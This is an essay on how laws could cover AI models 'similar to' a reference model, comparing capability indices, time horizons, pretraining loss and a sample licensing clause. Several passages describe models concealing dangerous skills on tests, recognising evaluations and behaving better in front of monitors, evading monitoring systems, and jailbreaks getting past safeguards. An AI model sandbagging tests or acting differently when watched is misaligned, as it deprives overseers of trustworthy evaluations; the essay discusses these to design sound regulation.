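Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two models are alike than shared correct answers, which any good model will give. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right, with four options per question. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions, and they would pick the same wrong option on about 13 of those. If they are instead both wrong on 120 questions and pick the same wrong option on 90 of those, something has made them alike.

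A standard formula turns the models' agreement into a score by removing the agreement expected by chance. Both models are right on 720 of the 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 90, so they agree on 81 per cent of the test. They would agree on about 65 per cent by chance. The score is (0.81 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.45, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

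A high score doesn't prove that one model came from the other. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that fools almost everyone, and companies train on much of the same public text, including its errors, so the tester needs unrelated models for comparison here too. The measure also gets harder to use as models improve, because two models that are each right 99 per cent of the time make only about ten mistakes each per 1,000 questions.

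The overlap in two models' mistakes also does not measure how dangerous they are. A weak model may share many mistakes with a strong one from the same family, and two equally dangerous models may share few. The measure could be useful in a narrower rule about shared flaws. If a trick gets past one model's safeguards, a regulator will want to know which other models it is likely to work on, and has reason to start with those that behave similarly.

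A developer could lower the similarity score by finding the reference model's characteristic mistakes and training them out of its own model, without changing much else. Regulators can make this harder by keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly. The developer would then have to change its model's behaviour across a wide range of subjects, which is more expensive and may make the model worse.

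### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges tests

Regulators can apply a rule about capability without knowing whether one model was derived from another, but they need a fair way to compare models that have often taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index places models and tests on one scale, so Epoch can estimate a model's capability from whichever results exist.

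In its simplest form, the method gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. It predicts the model's result as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known results. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On a test with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 169 should score about 60 per cent and a model at 174 about 71 per cent. On a much easier test, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, both would score over 99 per cent, so old, easy tests provide little information about new models.

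The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. In the scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The five-point gap between a model at 169 and one at 174 therefore has meaning only in relation to other models and the tests. It does not mean that the second model is 3 per cent more capable.

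### An example with GPT-6 Astra as the reference

Suppose a law names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its reference model and covers models with a similar score on the index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

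| Wording of the rule | Opus 5.5 (about 169) | Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon (166) | Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 points of Astra | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Within 3 points | Covered | Covered, at the edge | Not covered |
| Within 5 points | Covered | Covered | Covered, at the edge |
| No more than 2 points below | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The two narrowest bands exclude the strongest model, which a legislator worried about powerful AI would want to cover. The last rule includes it by setting a minimum but no maximum, like the phrase "similar to or greater than" in the drug analogue statute.

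Measurement error matters most for models near the edge of the band. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 was 152.0, with a range from 149.0 to 157.0. Fable 5.2's measured lead over Astra is exactly five points, so under the five-point rule there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that its true lead falls inside the band. If the error in a measured gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a model with a measured gap of three points has about a 21 per cent chance of lying outside the band. An agency could win that case if it had to show only that coverage was more likely than not, but a prosecutor probably couldn't prove coverage beyond reasonable doubt.

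In November Epoch adopted a better way to express this uncertainty, by making its calculation Bayesian. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this lets Epoch compare two models directly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, there is a 72 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The second figure is surprisingly high for a gap of about three points. Presumably much of the error is common to both models, because they take many of the same tests, and it cancels out when Epoch compares them.

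A legislature could use these probabilities instead of a band in points, for example by covering any model with at least a 25 per cent chance of being at least as capable as the reference. With Astra as the reference, the rule would cover Opus 5.5, which has a 28 per cent chance, but not Fable 5.1, which has a 1 per cent chance. This rule would take the uncertainty into account, but a developer would still have to wait for Epoch's calculation to learn whether its model was covered.

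Scores also change after publication. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164, which are three and two points lower than the later figures. Epoch's change of method moved scores by only about one point on average, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the new scores depend on how perfect results are treated. The formula never quite reaches 100 per cent, so the analyst has to choose a number to use instead. Such details could decide a case that depends on a difference of two points.

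The law would also have to specify who does the calculation. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes internal tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 on that version. That is 5.4 points above Epoch's figure, a larger difference than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the gaps between companies on its chart aren't like-for-like either.

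The frontier will soon move past any fixed band. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier crosses a five-point gap in a little over four months and a two-point gap in under two months. Progress is also uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's best score on its own version rose by about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A rule with a floor would keep covering the frontier, but, like California's fixed 2024 reference, it would gradually cover cheap models too.

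### Equal totals and unequal dangers

A single total can also hide how two models compare in the ability that the law is about. In Lee's breakdown of the index by field, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and scored 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Neither lead is much evidence of how the models compare in biology or hacking.

A rule based on overall scores would treat two models that both score 169 identically, even if one has 175 in mathematics and 163 in hacking and the other has the reverse. If hacking scores rise by about 14 points a year, as the overall index does, the second model is ten months ahead of the first in hacking, the field that worries the regulator.

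A model can also be dangerous without leading the field. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model matched the hacking scores the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The following month, in a controlled test, Epoch's researchers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model worked out how to attack six recent versions that didn't yet have the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

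A high total also does not guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The remedy is to score each danger separately, as the EU's Code of Practice does. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) shows what this might look like, with a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Separate scores are less precise, however, because each field has fewer than 20 tasks on average. A model that passes 10 of 20 tasks could easily have passed 8 or 12 by chance.

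A developer can try to avoid a capability rule by lowering its model's scores on the listed tests. It might leave out training data that helps with the tests, which may be harmless or even welcome, since a developer that really removes a dangerous skill has done what the law was meant to achieve. It might instead conceal the skill by training the model to do badly on questions of that type.

Kaplan argues that a general capability score is hard to manipulate because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This argument is more persuasive for coding, which customers pay for, than for knowledge of pathogens, which most customers would never miss. Regulators can add unpublished tests and give the model a little extra training before testing it. A model that has only learned to hide a skill often recovers it quickly, while a model that never had the skill needs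 much more training.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures capability in hours instead of points. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

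Jurors would find time horizons in hours easier to understand than index points. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A rule covering models with between half and twice the horizon of a 27-hour reference model would apply from 13.5 to 54 hours, and the frontier would pass the upper limit in 3.6 months if the trend continued. The frontier takes about as long to gain five points on Epoch's index, so measuring in hours wouldn't keep the reference model from becoming outdated.

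Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. If METR wanted five people to attempt one 27-hour task, it would have to pay for 135 hours of skilled work to get a single data point. The tasks need answers that somebody can check, which makes software tasks more suitable than tasks such as planning a fraud.

The horizon depends partly on the software around the model, which lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Developers can also get around a rule by moving ability out of the model and into that software. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 30 per cent of its attempts. If a separate program can recognise a correct solution, the chance that the two together solve the problem within five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. The developer could submit the model alone for testing and sell customers the combination.

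*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and finds the boundary between a model and a system unclear. It proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface. According to the paper, a Chinese criminal court blamed the developer of the chatbot application AlienChat for obscene output, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the application's other components had prompted the model to produce it.

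The regulator should test each model both in the form that customers buy and with strong tools and a stated budget for repeated attempts. Both models should get the same tools and budget so that the comparison is fair. The regulator should also leave some margin, because somebody will build better tools after the test. With an open-weight model, that person need not be a customer of the developer.

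### Pretraining loss and Kaplan's alternatives

Regulators can measure pretraining loss earlier than any of these scores. The loss on each token in a test text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token, based on the text before it. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 25 per cent gives 1.39. The model's loss is the average over the whole text, and a lower loss means better prediction.

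In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) supported the proposal for common limits with OpenAI's own figures. One advantage of the measure is that it might help predict new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the next OpenAI model would reach 0.70 in two and a half months.

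Comparing models from two companies is harder because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one company's method divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, the average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing average losses would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem. The companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, whereas OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

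Kaplan used four OpenAI models to show how much loss can miss, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If GPT-4.5 were the reference and the law covered any model with an equal or lower loss, it would not cover o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed a larger mismatch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's perplexity figures for the two models differ little, but the models are 26 points apart on Epoch's index. A change in how OpenAI splits text may partly explain why the perplexity figures are so close.

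A developer can also make its model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing the last phase of pretraining or using a different training objective. Inspectors could check the training methods for unexplained changes, but it is safer to use loss only as an early warning and base the legal limit on something else.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell as the underlying model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

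Kaplan would track several measures together instead of setting one limit on loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists a capability score taken after all training, such as Epoch's index, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss would remain as a warning sign. The evasion tests would suit a comparison between models quite well, since two models can be run on the same tasks under the same monitor. A law could cover any model that evaded the monitor at least as often as the reference model.

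The speed of research describes a company rather than a model. Two laboratories could use the same model and get very different results, depending on their staff, their computing power and how much work they gave the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. Regulators could use those figures to decide when a laboratory takes on duties, but the figures can't show whether its model resembles Astra.

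### Models that recognise a test

All the tests of capability and evasion are reliable only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises the test might score lower on dangerous tasks than it could, or behave better in front of a monitor than it otherwise would, without its developer intending either. Under a similarity rule, it would then wrongly appear weaker or safer than the reference model.

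Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, compare the results with records of how the model behaves for real users, and examine its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is reliable alone, and an outside tester who can only send questions to a finished product can do little more than make the tests realistic. Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with access much like an employee's, so that they could test models before release and see training records, including any sign that a developer had taught a model to recognise tests.

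METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to this arrangement. METR saw internal data and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and readers could at least see which conclusions rested on hidden evidence. A company contesting a decision that its model was too similar to a rival's would need more, because its experts can't challenge a measurement they can't see. The court would have to let them examine the evidence in confidence, even if it belonged to a competitor.

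## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A regulator needs more than a good measure of similarity. People also have to learn of the limit in time, and the rule has to keep working after redesigns, hold up as evidence and stay current. The table compares nine rules on these points.

| Rule | Notice | Evasion | Proof | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug analogue statute | Poor: a jury decides after the sale | Risky, because nobody knows the limit | Hard: experts disagree at each trial | Slow |
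| US fentanyl class definition | Good for anyone who knows the molecule | Easy with a different core, such as a nitazene's | Easy: a laboratory identifies the molecule | Slow, until a new family appears |
| UK ban on psychoactive effects | Good for most products, poor for poppers | Hard: a drug with no effect won't sell | Moderate: a laboratory test and an expert | Slow |
| US chip limits | Good: published figures | Easy in 2022, costly after 2023 | Easy: the maker publishes the specifications | Fast |
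| California's deleted 2024 clause | Poor: a forecast about a hypothetical model | Hard | Hard | Covers more cheap models each year |
| California's SB 53 | Good: the developer counts its compute | Easy with better methods or distillation | Easy with training records | Fast: strong models fall below the limit |
| EU "most advanced" test | Mixed: a clear trigger for notification, but an open legal test | Hard, though efficient models may go unnoticed | The developer must rebut a presumption | The reference moves, so equal dangers can get unequal treatment |
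| EU safe reference model | Good: the developer picks the reference | Possible with easy tests or small steps | The developer must show similarity | Standards may drift |
| Mythos and Fable order | Clear for Anthropic, none for its rivals | Easy on paper, but a second letter could follow | Easy: the order named the models | Untested: it lasted 18 days |

Rules that give good notice are mostly easy to avoid, because a limit that honest companies can check in advance also lets less honest ones stop just short of it. Nvidia, for example, could design the H20 around a published figure. Spice sellers had no such figure for "substantially similar", but people trying to obey the law had none either.

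The British ban mostly escapes this trade-off. Shopkeepers knew what it covered, and chemists couldn't design around it because customers wanted the same property that made the product illegal. The chip limits became harder to avoid for a similar reason once they depended on processing power, which buyers needed for training. Training compute is a poor choice by this standard, because customers don't choose a model for the 10^26 operations it took to train, and a developer loses nothing by getting the same ability from fewer. A capability limit is closer to the British ban, at least for skills that customers want.

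The difficulty of proof depends heavily on who has to prove what, and how often. American prosecutors must prove their case again at every analogue trial, whereas the European Commission decides once for each model and puts much of the burden of proof on the developer.

### Where the drug analogy breaks down

XLR-11 is always the same molecule, but a developer can change a model overnight and keep its name, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. This makes comparison harder for AI, because two experts may test different versions of one product. A law can fix the reference by requiring its developer to deposit a copy of the weights and record the file's hash, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. The hash proves which file an expert tested, but it can't measure resemblance, because even a slightly altered copy has a completely different hash. Enforcement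 is easier for AI, because a developer can correct a closed model for every customer at once, while nobody can correct powder already sold.

Drug sellers are numerous and hidden, but only a few companies, nearly all well known, can train a model near the frontier. This makes regulating by comparison easier for AI, because a regulator can write to each company, and arguments like those in *McFadden* about what a seller knew would seldom arise. But this holds only for models trained from scratch. People who fine-tune open-weight models, or distil closed ones through many small accounts, can be about as hard to find as drug sellers.

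A small group of regulated companies may also have a lot of influence over the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) by asking whether the AI industry should police itself and pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

AI regulators also have an advantage in timing, because they could rule on a model before its release. Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie sold XLR-11 on the non-binding advice of a lawyer and a chemist, and a jury decided the matter years later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei compared ruling before release to the testing of cars, aircraft and medicines, and wanted the government to block or reverse unsafe releases. But even a ruling before release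 can come too late, because developers use their models internally first. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of Fable 5.2. A rule about release wouldn't yet apply to them.

The most difficult difference for AI regulation is how quickly a reference model loses its importance. Fentanyl is as dangerous now as it was in 1986, so "similar to fentanyl" still describes the same danger. A stored model also keeps its abilities, but they matter less as software makers fix the flaws it could exploit, defenders get better tools, and other companies publish models that can do the same things. After a few years, the reference model may no longer be dangerous enough to justify the rule.

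The drug statute requires both similar structure and similar effect, and that test doesn't transfer well to AI either. An AI law that required both descent from the reference model and similar capability would miss an equally dangerous model that a rival had trained from scratch, so capability alone has to be enough. Descent can be a separate ground for coverage with a lower threshold, which is fair because a developer that deliberately copies a model knows it has done so.

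### A sample clause

The clause below covers hacking ability only. Its two tests are imaginary and its numbers are illustrative.

1. The reference model is Claude Mythos 5, in the copy that Anthropic has deposited with the Agency.
2. Nobody may release a covered model without a licence. A covered model is one that meets section 3 or section 4.
3. A model meets this section if it scores at least half as high as the reference model on either test, and its developer (a) used, altered or merged the reference model's weights, or (b) knowingly trained it on more than 100 million tokens of the reference model's answers.
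4. A model meets this section if it scores at least 90 per cent as high as the reference model on either test, however its developer made it.
5. The tests are the Exploit Test (200 tasks in attacking known software flaws) and the Network Test (20 simulated attacks on defended networks). The Agency keeps the tasks secret, gives both models the same tools and budget, and switches off any safeguards that it can.
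6. A developer may ask the Agency to rule on a model, or on a plan to train one. The Agency must answer within 45 days and publish its reasons. The ruling binds the Agency and prosecutors for one year, unless the developer withheld a material fact or has since made the model more capable.
7. This clause expires after two years unless the legislature renews it and confirms or replaces the reference model and the tests.

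The procedure in Section 6 follows a practice that works in other fields. An importer who doesn't know how European customs officers will classify a product can ask for a decision in advance, which normally binds customs authorities across the EU for three years. For AI, the procedure would let a developer get an answer from the body that enforces the law instead of guessing what a jury would decide. The drawback is that a developer could submit one variant after another to find the exact limit. The Agency could reduce this by restricting the number of requests.

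The two-year expiry in section 7 also has precedents. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons listed particular guns, extended to "copies or duplicates" of them, and lapsed after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. The 2018 order on fentanyl-related substances also began as temporary but became permanent. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but doesn't guarantee that they will do it well. Two years is also a long time in AI. If the best score on Epoch's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 28 points before the clause expires, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

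### Five models under the clause

Suppose the reference model solves 160 tasks on the Exploit Test and 15 on the Network Test. A model descended from it then falls under the clause if it solves at least 80 tasks on the Exploit Test or 8 on the Network Test. For any other model, the thresholds are 144 and 14.

| Model | Exploit Test | Network Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, fine-tuned for legal work | 150 | 14 | Covered by descent and by capability |
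| Smaller model distilled from the reference | 90 | 5 | Covered by descent, if the Agency can prove it |
| Rival built independently | 150 | 12 | Covered by capability |
| Weaker independent model with strong software | 100 alone, 155 as sold | 6 alone, 15 as sold | Not covered |
| The reference with added safeguards | 160 | 15 | Covered by descent and by capability |

The fine-tuned copy is the easiest case, because its maker knows where it came from. But a law firm that fine-tunes a closed Anthropic model through Anthropic's service never holds the weights, and the clause doesn't specify whether the firm or Anthropic is the "developer". If the firm is, a hundred such customers might need a hundred licences for nearly the same model.

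The distilled model's scores are too low for section 4, so the Agency has to prove under section 3 that the developer knowingly trained on Mythos's answers. This is difficult because a careful developer may have left few records. The developer could also avoid section 3 by distilling its model a second time, since the new model would learn from the intermediate model's answers instead of Mythos's. Extending the section to indirect training would close this gap, but might also cover companies that had only trained on web pages containing some of Mythos's answers.

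The clause covers the independent rival, as it should, but the rival's developer can't easily tell in advance whether the clause will apply. The developer can't run the tests until it has paid for the training, and a ruling on its plan would have to rely on a forecast. The test result is also uncertain. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of such work, a score of 150 has a standard error of about six tasks, so there is roughly a one in six chance that the model's true level is below 144, even if Mythos's own score is exact.

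The clause fails worst when a weaker model is combined with strong software. The model falls far below the limit when tested with the Agency's standard tools, yet customers and attackers can buy a product that performs about as well as Mythos. The Agency could test products as well as models, but then a company that had only written the software might need a licence, and every update could change whether one was required.

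The version with safeguards needs a licence, as the original does. That is defensible, because a thief or a jailbreaker might get past the safeguards, and the Agency can take the safeguards into account when it grants the licence. But the Agency can only switch off safeguards that are separate from the model, such as filters. If a developer trains the model itself to refuse, the model may score less than half of what Mythos did while keeping most of the skill. The Agency would have to retrain it slightly before testing, and the clause doesn't provide for that.

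### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has proposed a comparison that would apply inside AI companies, where a rule about release doesn't apply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an "early outline" of US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pacing the frontier means blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up, and the whole framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

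The speed limit is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this wording in full. The limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

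The proposal doesn't name the reference model for "significantly greater". The reference could be the company's previous model, its best released model or the best model from any company. Anthropic's unreleased November model would have to wait if the reference were Fable 5.2, but perhaps not if it were the September model. Anthropic has also begun its own 14-day trial, which applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). That wording could cover even a tiny advance, and it leaves open whether the frontier is Anthropic's or the whole industry's.

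A company would have fairly good notice of whether the rule applies, because it has all its own test results and would usually be comparing its own models. It would still need to know how many points on which test count as significant.

Evasion is easier. A company that improved its models by 14 index points a year and finished one every two months would gain about 2.3 points with each model. If "significantly greater" meant at least five points above the previous model, no model would trigger the wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that the third new model, about seven points ahead, would trigger another wait. Companies might also relabel their work as safety or security research, which Parekh notes is exempt from Anthropic's trial. Some of that research improves models generally.

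The companies hold nearly all the evidence. Comparing pretraining loss wouldn't settle much. Each laboratory measures it on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Evaluators inside the companies would help, though access may not settle every dispute. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from its report had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations' researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

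The proposal is less prone to becoming outdated than most of the rules in the first table. If the reference is a company's own earlier model, it updates without a new law, and each restriction ends automatically. Mistakes also have less serious consequences than in the drug cases, since a company that wrongly classifies its model as significantly better loses one use of it for two or three months.

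The main objection is that the wait is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use. At 14 points a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave that model only 2.3 to 3.5 points behind the new one. Lifland, who writes for the same group, estimates that the 60 to 90 day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement. The two estimates come from the same modelling project, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are.

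Lifland still thinks waiting periods are promising and wants longer ones, along with caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. He would prefer a pause while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If progress to a dangerous level took six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

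Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, he also notes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a lot for one company to give up. That is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary waits, because a law would delay all the American companies together. It doesn't address the criticism that the delay would be too short, though the agency's power to extend the delay might.

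### Alternatives to comparison

Supporters of fixed thresholds can argue that a company needs only its own records to apply one. But legislators have to choose a number, and people object both that it is too low and that it is too high. In October 2026 David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that set a threshold of 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). California's threshold is ten times higher, and it missed most of that year's Claude models. Covering too many companies or missing too many models does less harm when the duties are light.

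A regulator allowed to update the definition could keep it current and consider evidence that legislators don't have, but a court may disagree with the update. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a US energy law that covered "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted this to include motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 under the rule of deference that *Loper Bright* has since ended. Congress can protect an agency's definition by expressly authorising it, and can also shorten the usual period for public comment. But if it gives the agency very broad discretion, unelected officials will decide which companies the law covers, and a court might find that Congress has delegated too much.

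A regulator could also cover every unfamiliar model, as US law does with new chemicals, and stop covering each one once officials knew its abilities and risks. *Legal Considerations* notes that this would need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or a procedure for classifying models. It would also require a capable testing body. A June 2026 blueprint from a frontier developer, described by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), proposed strengthening the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this kind of evaluation.

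Rules that apply to companies avoid most arguments about whether two models are alike. Some, like California's full duties, depend partly on revenue. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small firms, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether they do. A revenue test would also miss a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could add a test based on spending on computing power, though a company that distilled its model cheaply might still fall below it.

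Rules on use apply to what someone does with a model, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, whichever model they use. Many such rules already exist, and they leave harmless uses alone. They work less well when the attacker is anonymous or abroad, and they usually apply only after the damage. If a model acts on its own, there may be no user to prosecute, though its developer could still be liable for carelessness. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants to keep that liability alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives "do not line up". A company may be unable to pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent them.
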